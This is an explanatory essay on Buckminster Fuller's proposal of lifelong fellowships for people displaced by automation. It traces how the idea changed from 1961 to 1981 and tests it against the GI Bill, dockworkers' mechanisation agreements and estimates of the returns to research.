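# Buckminster Fuller's proposal of life fellowships for people displaced by automation

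## What Fuller proposed, and how the proposal changed from 1969 to 1981

Richard Buckminster Fuller (1895–1983) was an American designer and inventor, best known for the geodesic dome, who spent much of his later life lecturing on how technology would change society. In *Operating manual for spaceship earth*, Fuller (1969) proposed that society give every unemployed person a life fellowship, a lifelong income for research, development or simply thinking. Fellows would have no duty to produce a result. He thought this would end workers' resistance to automation, the replacement of manual and clerical labour by machines and computers. He also expected the scheme to pay for itself, because an occasional fellow would make a discovery or invention valuable enough to cover the fellowships of everyone who made none.

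Fuller was responding to a common fear in the United States of the 1960s, that machines would put people out of work. In 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Toward Full Employment* said the country had to create eighty thousand new jobs every week for workers displaced by machines and for newcomers to the labour force. It quoted the union leader Walter Reuther, who said that this meant "a new DuPont every week". The Ad Hoc Committee's *The Triple Revolution* (1964), a memorandum by a group of academics and activists, ranked automation with nuclear weapons and the civil rights movement among the upheavals of the age, and called for a guaranteed income. Official opinion was calmer. According to Commentary's *Automation and the State*, the President's Council of Economic Advisers thought the federal government had a duty to encourage innovation, including automation, and the government was then paying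 two-thirds of the country's $16 billion bill for research and development. The magazine asked what would happen to the people who gained nothing from it, and compared the coal miners of the day with the handloom weavers of an earlier century.

Fuller had taken up the subject before either the article or the memorandum appeared. *Education automation* (Fuller, 1962) is the published version of a talk he gave on 22 April 1961 to a committee planning a new campus for Southern Illinois University. The education writer Audrey Watters quotes it at length in Hack Education (2015). Fuller told the planners that industry would still need people as consumers but not as workers, so society would have to "pay our population to go to school" and keep paying it to stay there. He wanted the public to think of this as "investment" and not as a dole. He predicted that scholars would remain at their universities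 for life and that worry about earning a living would disappear "forever, in the next decade". The talk contains an early form of the fellowship, but the payment is for study and goes to the whole population, and in the passages that Watters quotes Fuller does not estimate what the scholars' discoveries would be worth.

The book grew out of another talk to planners, which Fuller gave on 16 October 1967 at the fiftieth annual convention of the American Institute of Planners, held at the Shoreham Hotel in Washington. The talk's title was close to that of the book. WAMU, a local radio station, made the conference lectures into a series, *The next fifty years* (1968), and billed Fuller in one programme as "an elder statesman in planning". W. R. Ewald printed "An Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth" in his 1968 collection *Environment and Change*, where it runs to about fifty pages according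 to the *Social Sciences Citation Index Entries* for Fuller's work, and Simon and Schuster published its edition in 1969. One sentence of the book begins "Now in 1969", so Fuller revised the text after the talk, and 1969 is a safer date than 1967 for the wording of the fellowship proposal.

### The passage in "The Regenerative Landscape"

The fellowship comes up in chapter 8, the last of the book, after some pages on tools and mass production. Fuller observes that working people are afraid automation will take their jobs. He includes everyone on a salary as well as factory workers, and mentions school teachers and college professors. They fear they will no longer be able to earn a living, a phrase he says is short for "earning the right to live". If people have to earn that right, he reasons, then an early death is normal and a good life is the exception. He adds that in earlier ages success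 seemed so abnormal that only kings and nobles were entitled to regular meals.

Fuller's reading of the phrase "earning a living" is not convincing, since nobody who uses it supposes that the unemployed deserve to die. His underlying point is sounder. Where wages are the only secure source of income, people who lose their jobs to a machine also lose their claim to food and shelter, however much the machine produces.

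Fuller expected machines to produce a great deal of wealth, which he defined as the capacity to support human life in the days ahead. In his definition, wealth consists of physical energy and know-how, not money. He argued that automation can multiply the energy part far faster than muscle and routine brainwork can. He reserved for people the job of working out which new tasks the machines should take on.

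Fuller then writes that we must give "each human who is or becomes unemployed" a life fellowship "in research and development or in just simple thinking". He intends the fellowships to put this waiting wealth to use and to undo automation's "postponement by organized labor".

The condition for a fellowship is unemployment, whatever the cause. A typesetter replaced by a computer qualifies, but so does someone whose employer went bankrupt or someone who has never had a job. Fuller writes "human" rather than "American", and earlier in the book he complains that a top toolmaker in India earns in a month what he would earn in a day for the same work in Detroit. A worldwide scheme would therefore suit his argument, though he does not spell one out. He also does not say whether people who resign to collect the fellowship have "become" unemployed, though on a literal reading they have. In the next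 paragraph he broadens the proposal further, writing of "universal" fellowships that will give "everybody" a chance to develop their faculties. He may just have been careless, but he also foresaw production that ran entirely on machines and inanimate power, which would leave everybody unemployed.

Fuller seems to have chosen the word "fellowship" deliberately. A university awards a fellowship to someone it thinks well of, and Fuller knew how people felt about the alternative, which he calls "publicly degrading". Some pages earlier, he had used the same word for the GI Bill, the law that sent American veterans of the Second World War to college.

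Fellows may explore, experiment, build prototypes or just think. Thinking needs no further purpose, because Fuller holds that a man must be able to think truthfully, and act on it, "without fear of losing his franchise to live". By his estimate, one in every 100,000 fellows "probably will make a breakthrough" that more than pays for the other 99,999 fellowships.

Fuller expects many fellows to go fishing, and he approves. He thinks fishing gives people who were frustrated when young room to think clearly, look back over their lives and remember the curiosities they had to give up. This commits him more firmly than anything else in the chapter to requiring nothing of fellows in return, since no committee could tell whether a fellow in a boat was thinking or only fishing.

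Fuller also proposes turning office towers into housing once machines have taken over clerical work, because a few basements will hold all the equipment that processes information.

Fuller writes that, "historically speaking", these steps will come "within the next decade", and that "there is no doubt about it", though he allows for "much social crisis" on the way. By the end of that decade, in 1979, no country had adopted anything of the kind.

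The 1969 proposal sets a near date but gives few details. Fuller does not say how much a fellow would receive, who would run the scheme, or whether a government, an industry or a new body would pay for it. He gives no rule for selecting fellows, which is consistent with entitling anyone without a job, and he provides for no review of what they do afterwards. He also does not say whether a fellow who takes a job keeps the money, although "life" suggests so. Earlier in the book he wrote that humanity "can afford to do anything it needs and wishes to do", which may explain why he gave no budget. Anyone estimating the cost of the proposal has to supply the missing figures, and is then costing a scheme that Fuller did not specify.

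### "This nonsense of earning a living"

Fuller returned to the subject within a year. On 30 March 1970, *New York* magazine printed an "Environmental Teach-In" by Elizabeth Barlow in which he appeared alongside the biologist Paul Ehrlich. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Putting myself out of a job* and *This Nonsense of Earning a Living*, a post on Jason Kottke's weblog, later reprinted his contribution, and the wording in the two reprints matches.

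In the 1970 magazine piece, Fuller attacks the idea of earning a living more harshly than in the 1969 book. He calls it an "absolutely specious notion" and blames it on Malthus and Darwin, or at least on a popular idea of them, according to which people must justify their right to exist. He says this is why we keep inventing jobs, such as "inspectors of inspectors" and people making instruments for them. In the book, he wrote that one fellow in 100,000 "probably" makes a breakthrough, but in the magazine he calls it "a fact today" that one person in ten thousand can make one. He explains neither the tenfold increase nor the greater certainty. He also widens the benefit, from paying for the other fellowships to supporting "all the rest" of us.

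Fuller does not mention the fellowship, or any other income, in this passage. He says that the true business of people is to go back to school and take up whatever they were thinking about before somebody told them they had to earn a living, which is closer to the 1961 talk than to the book. Readers who know him only from this quotation see his complaint about work and his faith in inventors, but not the fellowship that was supposed to connect them. Ehrlich agreed that Americans worked too much, but while Fuller wanted people out of the factories so that the factories could produce more, Ehrlich wanted the country to find out how much it really needed to produce and then produce that in a relaxed way.

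### The version of 1981

During the 1970s Fuller wrote for newspapers and magazines and submitted statements to congressional committees, to the House in 1976 for hearings on American cities and to the Senate in 1977 on energy research and small business. He set out the fellowship again in *Critical Path* (1981), at much greater length and with most of its terms changed.

In 1981 Fuller starts from people who have jobs rather than from the unemployed. He claims that about 60 per cent of American jobs produce no real wealth, and his examples are insurers who insure other insurers, officials who check up on officials, and again the inspectors of inspectors. The figure comes from the World Game, his long-running exercise in planning the use of the world's resources. Most of these people drive to work, and by pricing petrol at over a million dollars a gallon he calculates that it would be cheaper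 to pay them to stay at home. On page 223 he offers full pay to three groups: the holders of useless jobs, the teachers and professors whose lessons would be given on video cassette, and "yesterday's workers", whose jobs would go to machines. Forty pages later he is "paying everybody handsome fellowships to stay at home". In 1969 the fellowships went to people who had already lost their jobs, whereas now people would leave their jobs because they had been given fellowships.

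Fuller finally gives a sum, but it is hard to read as a pay scale. He asks which costs more, "a billionaire's lifelong $400,000-a-day fellowship" for every job-holder or the $4 million worth of petrol that he thinks each of them burns in a day's commuting. At that rate a fellow would receive $146 million a year. Fuller says that nobody could spend it and that people would rarely spend even $4,000 a day. He uses the figure to argue that even an absurd stipend would cost less than the drive to work. Together with the "full pay" on page 223, it leaves the real amount about as uncertain as it was in 1969. The billionaire idea also appears in the title of a December 1978 article, "How Can We Have Four Billion Billionaires?", which is listed in the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Articles by Fuller*. The world's population was then about four billion.

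Fuller thought people with such incomes would not buy everything in sight, because they would want to travel and would find possessions a nuisance on the road. He was generalising from his own life. In his 1975 lectures, the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Everything I Know*, he says that he had owned 45 cars, one after another, and that after 1958 he kept leaving them at airports with no chance of going back for them. He was soon travelling more than 100,000 miles a year, and he began renting cars instead. The 1969 proposal did not restrict what fellows could buy or rent, but in *Critical Path* they may buy only what they use up and must rent everything durable. If they rent more than they can use, "the system will call the excess back".

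Unpaid volunteers would do the work that remained. Fuller compares them to amateur athletes competing for a place on an Olympic team. To join a production team, candidates would have to show that they could do the job better than anyone else available, and a waiting list would supply a replacement whenever someone left. The first version had no such selection, but here people compete for permission to work, although everyone receives the income. Fuller does not say who would set the tests, or what would happen if too few people volunteered for the dull or dirty jobs. His remedy for drudgery is for the teams to keep inventing more automation.

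A few pages before he discusses the volunteers, Fuller describes a second way of getting the work done, which does not fit well with the first. He treats production as a service that each person owes, and calculates that 40 hours a week, 49 weeks a year, for 40 years comes to 78,400 hours, or about 11 per cent of an eighty-year life. He assumes that better machines will cut this by half. He would have people serve the remainder in a block, six days a week and eight hours a day, as soldiers and medical interns do, because spreading it over a lifetime of short weeks would only tie them to one place and fill the roads at weekends. He calculates that this would take 754 weeks, or fourteen and a half years, but he mistakenly writes half of 78,400 as 36,200 instead of 39,200, and the correct figure would be nearly sixteen years. In his timetable, students serve from 21 to 25, return to university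 for three years, and serve again from 28 to 38, when they still have more than half their lives ahead of them.

It is unclear how one person could live under both arrangements. Nobody would need to owe fourteen years of service if volunteers queued for every post. If everybody does owe the service, the fellowship is closer to an early pension than to the open grant of 1969. Fuller calls the hours "required" in one place and promises "complete freedom of choice" in another. He may have meant the service as a step towards the volunteer teams, or as an illustration of how little labour was still necessary, but he does not say so.

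He still does not say who would pay, and he is vague about management. He writes that computers "will prove to society" that the plan saves money and that "the system" takes back surplus goods. In *Buckminster Fuller as Captain of Spaceship Earth*, the historian Anker (2011) traces this thinking to Fuller's time in the Navy and to the technocratic ideas of the 1930s. Anker finds in Fuller's work of the 1970s an elitist world without politics, with designers in command. That would explain why Fuller says so little about administration, and it fits his description of himself as "not a political revolutionary". But Fuller was not hostile to popular rule. In 1961 he hoped that two-way television would allow a "constant referendum of democracy", and in *Critical Path* he says that only a self-educated democratic society can solve the world's problems. He does not explain in either period how the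 public's wishes would lead to the monthly payment.

Several parts of the proposal stayed the same between 1969 and 1981. The income still lasts for life, and office towers, where Fuller remarks in 1981 that nobody sleeps despite the good plumbing, still become apartments. Fellows still begin by asking themselves what they were thinking about before somebody told them to earn a living. In 1981 Fuller also still expects inventions, now from "millions of humans", but his pages on the fellowship give no odds of a breakthrough, and savings on petrol, rather than breakthroughs, now pay for the programme. In 1961 he had predicted that people would have to earn a living for only ten more years, and in 1969 he again predicted ten. In 1981 he calls the whole programme "immediately possible of development" but sets no date.

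## How the fellowship was meant to end resistance to automation

Fuller argued that workers resist automation because it threatens their income. A typesetter, for example, has good reason to keep the computer out of the print shop, and his union delays it on behalf of all its members. Fuller reasoned that a secure income for life would remove this motive. Unions would then stop obstructing automation, employers would install the machines, and output would rise.

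In the chapter that contains the proposal, Fuller credits the unions' fight for jobs and wages with making mass production possible. Factories cannot turn out goods by the million unless millions of people can buy them, and in his account they could because unions had fought to raise wages and stop employers cutting the workforce. Lower prices and better products followed. But by 1969 he thought the same defence of jobs was holding production back. He wrote that some "great labor leaders" already understood this and were eager to persuade their members.

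Paying individuals, however, does not meet the unions' own interests. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Automation Progress vs Problem* pointed out in 1963 that automation also made unions insecure by reducing their membership and dues. A typesetter on a fellowship may be content, but the printers' union has still lost a member.

If the fellowship paid less than their jobs, workers would still have some reason to resist automation. They would also have to trust that the money would come, since payments would start only after they lost their jobs.

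### Why Fuller wanted a fellowship and not a dole

Fuller expected people to refuse or resent the money if it came as charity. He argued that people were ashamed of the dole because they mistakenly thought bankers and capitalists created wealth, and "no free and healthy individual" wants a handout from another man. He believed that once society realised wealth belonged to everybody, like air and sunlight, people could accept a high standard of living without embarrassment. He calls the grant an "annual" fellowship in that passage, perhaps because he pictured yearly instalments.

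Fuller's evidence was the GI Bill of 1944. In his telling, several million healthy, well-trained young people left the forces after the Second World War and found few jobs, because industry had automated during the war. Society could hardly call them unfit, so it sent them to college and described the money as a reward for their service. He wrote that this produced billions of dollars of new wealth and the greatest prosperity humanity had known. The radio producers Hearing Voices later summarized his idea by asking what would happen if we put "the whole world on the G.I. Bill."

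Fuller relies on two different reasons people might take the money with dignity. Veterans on the GI Bill could feel that they had earned it, but the unemployed typesetter would have to feel that he owned a share of the common wealth. That feeling is harder to teach, and the GI Bill is not evidence that anyone can teach it.

### What the GI Bill did

Under the law, veterans with 90 days' service qualified for a year of education, and those with longer service for up to four years. *Going to War and Going to College* (Bound and Turner, 1999) reports that the government paid up to $500 a year for tuition and expenses, enough at the time for Harvard. It also paid a monthly stipend, which covered about half of what a single veteran gave up by not working and about 70 per cent for a married one. Like Fuller's fellowship, the law had no means test and no test of ability.

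Fuller has the order of events wrong. President Roosevelt signed the law on 22 June 1944, about two weeks after D-Day, when most veterans were still in uniform. Congress was acting on a forecast of unemployment. According to the National Archives' *Servicemen's Readjustment Act (1944)*, the Department of Labor had estimated that 15 million men and women from the armed services would be unemployed after the war. Unemployment never reached that scale, and the national rate stayed near 4 per cent from 1946 to 1948.

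Many veterans were nonetheless out of work for a time. A September news report was headlined *One vet out of eight belongs to 52-20 jobless pay club* (1946). ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reports that 1.7 million were still drawing jobless pay after a year, and that many went to college to wait for the job market to improve. Fuller was therefore partly right about the veterans' difficulty, but wartime automation is a poor explanation for it. Millions had left the forces within months of each other, while factories were changing over from war production.

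The "52-20 club" in that headline complicates Fuller's contrast between a fellowship and a dole. He admired the GI Bill for not being a dole, but it also contained an unemployment allowance of $20 a week for up to 52 weeks. *The G.I. Bill*, an encyclopedia entry, says that nearly 9 million veterans drew the allowance between 1944 and 1949, at a cost of $4 billion. That was more than the roughly 8 million who used the education benefits, of whom only some 2.2 million went to college.

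The allowance also met the usual suspicions, even though its recipients had served in the military. Milestone Documents' *GI Bill* recounts that opponents said it would discourage men from looking for work, and that Representative John Rankin of Mississippi claimed most of his state's Black veterans would stay idle for a year if they could get it. In 1946 General Erskine, who ran the federal retraining agency, was still worried about men "who could get jobs but won't". But only 14 per cent of veterans used the full year, according to the American Legion's *The GI Bill*. That helps Fuller on a different point, since it suggests that most people offered an income without work did not choose to keep living on it, although this income was small and temporary.

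The prospect of paid study seems to have changed what soldiers hoped to do. Turner and Bound (2002), in *Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide*, cite an Army survey in which 7 per cent of enlisted men planned further education or training before the benefits were announced. Afterwards, 29 per cent of white men and 43 per cent of Black men expressed a definite interest. Expressing an interest takes less commitment than making a plan, but the increase is large.

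The law's effect on education is harder to measure. Veterans made up about 70 per cent of male students just after the war, but many of them would have gone to college anyway, and the forces had already rejected men who were unfit or could not read. To get round this, Bound and Turner compared men born a few years apart. More than three-quarters of white men born between 1920 and mid-1926 served in the war, while those born slightly later mostly missed it. The older group had more education than the general trend predicts, which suggests that service and benefits together raised attainment. Their preferred estimates put the gain at between 0.23 and 0.28 years of college per veteran, with a rise of 5 or 6 percentage points in the share who finished a degree. They call the war "less of a watershed" than people often suppose. Their 1999 abstract describes the gain as "moderate", but the abstract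 of the 2002 journal version of *Going to War and Going to College* calls it "substantial".

These estimates cover only white men, and they cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of serving in a war. Stanley (2003), in *College Education and the Midcentury GI Bills*, came closer to isolating the effect of the money by using the date on which the Korean War version of the law stopped accepting new entrants. He concluded that the two laws together probably raised college attainment among men born between 1921 and 1933 by 15 to 20 per cent. He also found that the gains went mainly to veterans from the better-off half of families, which is a bad sign for a scheme aimed at displaced factory workers.

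Bound and Turner calculated that veterans responded to the fall in the cost of college about as strongly as later students responded to ordinary changes in tuition. This bears on Fuller's theory of dignity, because one would expect a stronger response from veterans if the sense of an earned reward had mattered much. The law did have larger effects than the later Pell grants for poorer students, but Bound and Turner give practical explanations: few people in the 1940s could pay for college themselves, and a veteran could tell at once whether he qualified.

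The GI Bill's results for Black veterans depended on where they were born. Turner and Bound found that those born outside the South gained between 0.30 and 0.41 years of college, at least as much as white veterans, while those born in seven southern states had no measurable gain. The law did not mention race, but segregation confined most of these men to about a hundred small, underfunded colleges, which turned away an estimated 20,000 veterans. On-the-job training was just as hard to get. In March 1946, only 6 of Atlanta's 246 programmes for veterans had any Black participants. A stipend is much less useful to people whom institutions will not admit. The same would be true for a fellow who needed a laboratory for research, though not for one who only wanted to do what Fuller called "simple thinking".

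Claims that the law repaid its cost many times over rest on uncertain estimates. The education and training programmes had cost $14.5 billion by 1956, and the National Archives repeats a Veterans Administration estimate that extra income tax alone would cover this several times. The American Legion gives a return of $7 for every dollar but cites no source. The figure appears to come from a 1988 staff analysis for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, which looked only at college education. The analysis compared about $7 billion of spending with $35.6 billion of extra output over 35 years and $12.8 billion of extra tax, a ratio of 6.9 to 1. But people pay tax out of what they earn, so adding the two sums counts some of the money twice. Without the tax, the ratio is about 5 to 1. Even that assumes that two in five of the veterans at college would not have gone without the law, and that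 their degrees caused their higher earnings.

A more recent version of the GI Bill gave many of its users a much worse return. Barr and Kawano studied the version for those who served after September 2001 and found that it lowered average earnings nine years after leaving the Army by $900 a year, on a base of $32,000. Veterans had spent time in college that they could have spent gaining work experience, and the loss was larger for those with lower test scores. Fuller might reply that earnings are the wrong measure, since he wanted people to stop working for wages. But then he could not cite the GI Bill's "billions of dollars" as support, because the case for those billions also rests largely on what veterans earned.

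The veterans in Fuller's example also differed from the workers he wanted to help. Most of the veterans were young. About half of those born between 1923 and 1928 used the education benefits, but among men born five years earlier the share was between 27 and 40 per cent. Bound and Turner suggest that the older men had jobs to return to and less interest in school. Workers displaced by automation were often older still, and many had little schooling. In Time's *The Automation Jobless*, Michigan's director of employment security, Max Horton, said that two-thirds of his state's unskilled and semi-skilled unemployed had not finished high school. He doubted that jobs would be waiting for them after retraining. A new retraining scheme in California drew 100 applicants in six months. Fuller's fellowship avoids Horton's objection because it does not require a job at the end.

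Fuller took the GI Bill, which its supporters valued as a way back to work, and proposed a version that would last for life. The GI Bill paid for four years at most, and officials thought this limit was a merit. The Social Security Administration's *President's Commission on Veterans' Pensions* (1956) summarises the findings of a commission under General Omar Bradley, which held that prompt, temporary help had met the government's obligation to able-bodied veterans and removed the need to give them pensions for life.

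### Income for machines on the docks

American ports provide a closer test of Fuller's bargain than the GI Bill, which required nothing from the unions. Port employers offered dockworkers income in return for accepting machines.

The West Coast longshoremen's union and the employers' Pacific Maritime Association signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement in October 1960. The employers paid about $29 million into a fund over the following years. In return they could bring in machinery and drop work rules that had kept gangs large and made men handle the same cargo twice. They promised not to lay off any fully registered longshoreman because of a machine, and to pay him for at least 35 hours a week if mechanisation cut his work. A man with 25 years' service received $7,920 on retiring at 65, or could leave at 62 and draw the same sum in monthly payments.

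For about a decade this worked much as Fuller would have predicted. Employers brought in the machines, older men left with payouts, and trade grew so fast that the weekly guarantee was never needed. But in July 1971 West Coast longshoremen began a strike that lasted 134 days in total. They wanted a stronger pay guarantee and the work of packing and unpacking containers, which had moved inland to cheaper labour.

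New York's longshoremen belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, and made a different deal. They accepted a cut in gang size from 20 men to 17 in exchange for a guaranteed annual income. From 1966 an eligible man was guaranteed pay for 1,600 hours a year, and the next contract raised this to 2,080 hours, a full working year. He had to report for work and take what was offered, so he was not free to spend the year fishing and thinking, as Fuller's fellows would have been. The guarantee did not end the dispute over containers in New York either. The union wrote rules that reserved container packing near the port for its members, and the legal fight over them reached the Supreme Court in 1980 and again in 1985.

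Both agreements protected men who were already on the docks. On the West Coast, even the second tier of registered longshoremen, who worked beside the others, had no share in the fund. Commentary complained that automation bargains in general did nothing for the worker displaced last year or the young person looking for a first job. Fuller's offer is better on this point because it goes to anyone who is unemployed. But a union negotiates for its members, and employers have no obvious reason to pay for anyone else, so an offer that wide would have to come from outside collective bargaining.

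The most recent dispute suggests that higher pay does not always persuade workers to accept automation. In October 2024 the same International Longshoremen's Association struck at ports from Maine to Texas. The strike ended after three days, when employers offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, which would take the top basic rate from $39 to $63 an hour. The union accepted the rise but did not settle on automation until January 2025. The contract, which members ratified the next month, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and protects jobs where employers bring in other new machinery. A wage rise differs from an income that continues after the job has gone, and nobody offered the longshoremen a fellowship. Still, they chose to keep the work when they could have asked for a lifelong income guarantee in exchange for accepting the machines, as their predecessors had asked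 for an annual one.

### Status, skill and bargaining power

People who lose a job lose more than income. A crane driver also has a skill that took years to learn, the respect of people who know how hard the work is, and a say in how the port runs. Even a large stipend with an honourable name replaces none of these. If they matter as much as the wage, Fuller's proposal removes only one reason for resistance.

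Fuller's book suggests how he would have answered. He thought that people use specialised skills only until they have built a tool to do the job better, and that those who competed with machines were wasting the one ability machines lacked. On this view, the crane driver would come to take pride in something better, an interest he had abandoned in youth. This may be true of many people, and it was certainly true of Fuller, who had spent his life on projects of his own choosing. But a man of 55 who is proud of his work on the docks may not feel that he abandoned anything to do it.

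Fuller's proposal deals less well with bargaining power. He expected politicians to let computers resolve their conflicts, as airline passengers trust the instruments that land a plane in fog. But the passengers all want to reach the same runway, while workers and employers disagree about who should get what. A longshoreman who dislikes his terms can join a strike that shuts the port, but a fellow whose payments shrink has no work to withhold and would have to rely on his vote.

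## Whether one breakthrough could pay for 100,000 fellowships

Fuller's claim that one discovery would pay for everyone else's fellowship depends on his theory of wealth, which he sets out in the two chapters before the proposal. He disliked hearing people say "it costs too much" to clean the air or desalinate sea water. He argued that governments that said this always found the money for a war, and he concluded that neither politicians nor bankers knew what wealth was.

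Fuller distinguishes wealth from money by imagining a billionaire on a burning ship with no lifeboats. The man has his share certificates, title deeds and gold with him, but if he holds on to the gold, he will sink slightly faster than everyone else. Fuller therefore measures wealth as the number of days ahead for which a society is physically prepared to support a given number of people.

Fuller defined wealth as energy and know-how. Because energy can be neither created nor destroyed, he reasoned that the energy part could not shrink. He thought know-how could only grow, because even a failed experiment saves people from wasting more time on a false idea. He concluded that using wealth increases it.

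Fuller's argument is stronger for know-how than for energy. Societies do sometimes forget things, but any number of people can use an idea without using it up. A fixed amount of energy, however, can become less useful. After a car burns a gallon of petrol, the energy still exists in the warm air and exhaust, but it will not move the car again. Fuller knew this, and in the same chapter he warns against living on fossil fuels. He counted on sunlight, wind and tides to replace them, but people have to build the equipment to capture that energy.

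Fuller illustrated how wealth grows with the United States, whose worth in 1810 he put at $3 billion. He estimated that the country's capital would be worth $10 trillion by 1970, and said the wisest leaders of 1810 would have thought such an investment insane. That rise of more than 3,000-fold over 160 years is only about 5 per cent a year, in dollars that had lost much of their value and for a population some 28 times as large. His figure of over a quadrillion dollars for the world's industrial capital is plainly wrong, because it would have left the United States with about 1 per cent of the total.

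Even if Fuller was right about wealth, fellows would need money for rent right away, and a treasury can get it only by taxing, borrowing or creating it. New know-how brings in revenue later, once somebody has turned it into goods and people have earned taxable income from them. Fuller came close to seeing this problem when he complained that company accounts record know-how only as a salary cost and give inventors no credit beyond small royalties, since value that never appears in anyone's accounts is very hard to tax.

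### What the breakthrough would have to be worth

Suppose there is one breakthrough for every N fellows, each fellow costs c over a lifetime, and the treasury receives a share t of the gain from the breakthrough. The fellowships pay for themselves if the gain is at least Nc/t.

Fuller named no stipend in 1969, so any figures here are illustrative. At $30,000 a year for 40 years, one fellow costs $1.2 million. A reasonable value for t is 25 per cent, roughly the share of national income that American governments collect in tax. The table applies these figures to both of Fuller's ratios and to a looser one from Hearing Voices, which says that someone with a better strain of rice or an improved transistor could support the next 1,000 people, or even 100,000.

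| Fellows per breakthrough | Origin of the ratio | Cost of fellowships | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Fuller, 1969 | $120 billion | $480 billion |
| 10,000 | Fuller, 1970 | $12 billion | $48 billion |
| 1,000 | Hearing Voices | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |

A gain of $480 billion over 40 years is $12 billion a year, or about 0.04 per cent of the present American economy. Some inventions, such as the transistor, have been worth far more. Fuller's argument is weakest on the odds of such a breakthrough, for which he gave no evidence.

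The ratio is also only an average. If each fellow has an independent chance of one in 100,000, a pool of 100,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of producing no breakthrough and a 26 per cent chance of producing two or more. A pool of a million would almost certainly produce at least one, but would have a 46 per cent chance of producing fewer than the ten it needed. A national government could bear that risk more easily than a union fund or a city could.

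Timing matters as well, because the stipends start at once and the gain may come decades later. At 5 per cent interest, 40 years of stipends for 100,000 people have a present value of about $51 billion. A gain of $206 billion would be enough if it all arrived on the first day, but it would have to be $546 billion if it arrived after 20 years and $890 billion if it arrived after 30.

Some fellows would otherwise have gone back to work. If a quarter of them would have held jobs each producing $60,000 a year, the country would lose $60 billion of output over the 40 years and the treasury would lose $15 billion in tax. The lost output raises the gain needed, before interest, from $480 billion to $540 billion. But the treasury would save whatever it now pays these people in unemployment benefit and other support.

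The main cost to the country as a whole is the output the fellows would otherwise have produced, because the stipend only moves spending power from taxpayers to fellows. If the fellows had no other work, the scheme could therefore make the country better off and still be a large net cost to the government. Fuller wrote that the breakthrough would "more than pay for" the other fellowships, but he did not say whether he meant their cost to the country or to the government.

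Finally, somebody else might have made the same discovery anyway. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. If a fellow finds something worth $12 billion a year that another inventor would have found five years later, the fellowships have added $60 billion, an eighth of the amount needed to pay for them.

### What research returns

Fuller's general idea that a few successes can pay for many failures is well supported for organised research. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) estimated the social return to American research and development, meaning the gain to everyone, not only the investor. If the country did no research for one year and then resumed the same projects, it would save one year's research budget, about 2.7 per cent of national income. But every later advance would arrive a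 year late, leaving income about 1.8 per cent lower from then on. At a 5 per cent discount rate, that permanent loss is worth 36 per cent of a year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a return of $13.30 for each dollar spent.

Jones and Summers compare all research spending with all growth, so their estimate includes the projects that came to nothing. They also attribute all of that growth to research, which is generous. When they allow for an average delay of 20 years, the return on each dollar falls to $4.90. When they include the cost of the new machines and buildings needed to put ideas into use, it falls to between $4 and $5.30. Counting longer lives and benefits to other countries raises it again, possibly above $20. They suggest about $5 as a conservative figure.

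When the treasury receives a quarter of the gain, research has to return $4 per dollar for the government to recover its spending. Average research returns slightly more than that even on the conservative figure. The return on additional research is less certain. Jones and Summers put it at $3.70 to $11.40, depending on how much today's discoveries make later ones easier. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, adapted their method to additional spending and concluded that science policy and advocacy for skilled immigration probably deserved funding. It remained sceptical that faster innovation should be society's first priority, and was unsure how much to trust its own model.

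The treasury's share could be well below a quarter. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) used profits and productivity growth in American business between 1948 and 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. On a breakthrough worth $480 billion, the inventor's share would be under $11 billion, so even taxing all of it would not cover fellowships costing $120 billion. The state would have to collect the money from the wider economy, and it cannot easily tax benefits such as longer lives or free software.

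Research spending also buys different things from a stipend. Jones and Summers report that 63 per cent of American research money goes on developing particular products and processes, and only 17 per cent on basic research. Research money pays for trained people, chosen by employers, to work with equipment and colleagues, while Fuller's fellows would get time and an income.

The United States spends about $500,000 a year on research for each full-time researcher. For a rough estimate, suppose that some fellows would do as well as an average researcher with the same funding, and that the rest would produce nothing of value. If research returned $5 per dollar spent, each productive fellow would bring the treasury $625,000 a year and cost $500,000 in research expenses, leaving $125,000 to pay about four stipends. Roughly one fellow in four would therefore have to be as good as an average researcher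 to cover everyone's stipends. At a return of $13.30 per dollar, one in 39 would be enough. If only one fellow in 100,000 were productive, that person would have to be worth about 2,600 average researchers at the higher return, or 24,000 at the lower one.

### Whether unselected people could do it

Fuller might answer that nobody can pick the right people in advance. Jones and Summers cite some evidence for this from research on a venture capital firm, where the partners' first scores for new companies barely predicted later returns. But those partners were ranking founders who already had a company to sell. Their poor record is a reason to fund more of the people who apply, but it has little bearing on people who have never wanted to invent anything.

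Bell, Chetty, Jaravel and colleagues (2019) provide better support in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, which linked the patents of 1.2 million American inventors to tax records. Children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Among New York pupils, mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor. Growing up around inventors mattered a great deal, and children tended to invent in the same fields as the inventors near them. The economists calculated that the country would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and people from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families.

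Fuller was probably right that a great deal of talent goes unused. But these children lacked contact with inventors, and a displaced typesetter who receives a stipend at 50 would have needed that contact about 40 years earlier. The fellowship might do more for his children, if he spent his free time building things with them.

The closest precedent for giving researchers time and freedom is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation. In the period covered by *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), it funded biologists for five years at a time, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. The paper compared 73 of the institute's investigators with similar scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on shorter government grants for specified projects. It estimated that the institute's support raised the number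 of papers by 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The institute's investigators also produced more flops, as one would expect of people taking larger risks. These results favour Fuller's kind of freedom over close supervision. However, the institute chose its investigators from among the best biologists in the country and reviewed them after five years, so the comparison is not evidence of what freedom would do for people chosen only because they had no job.

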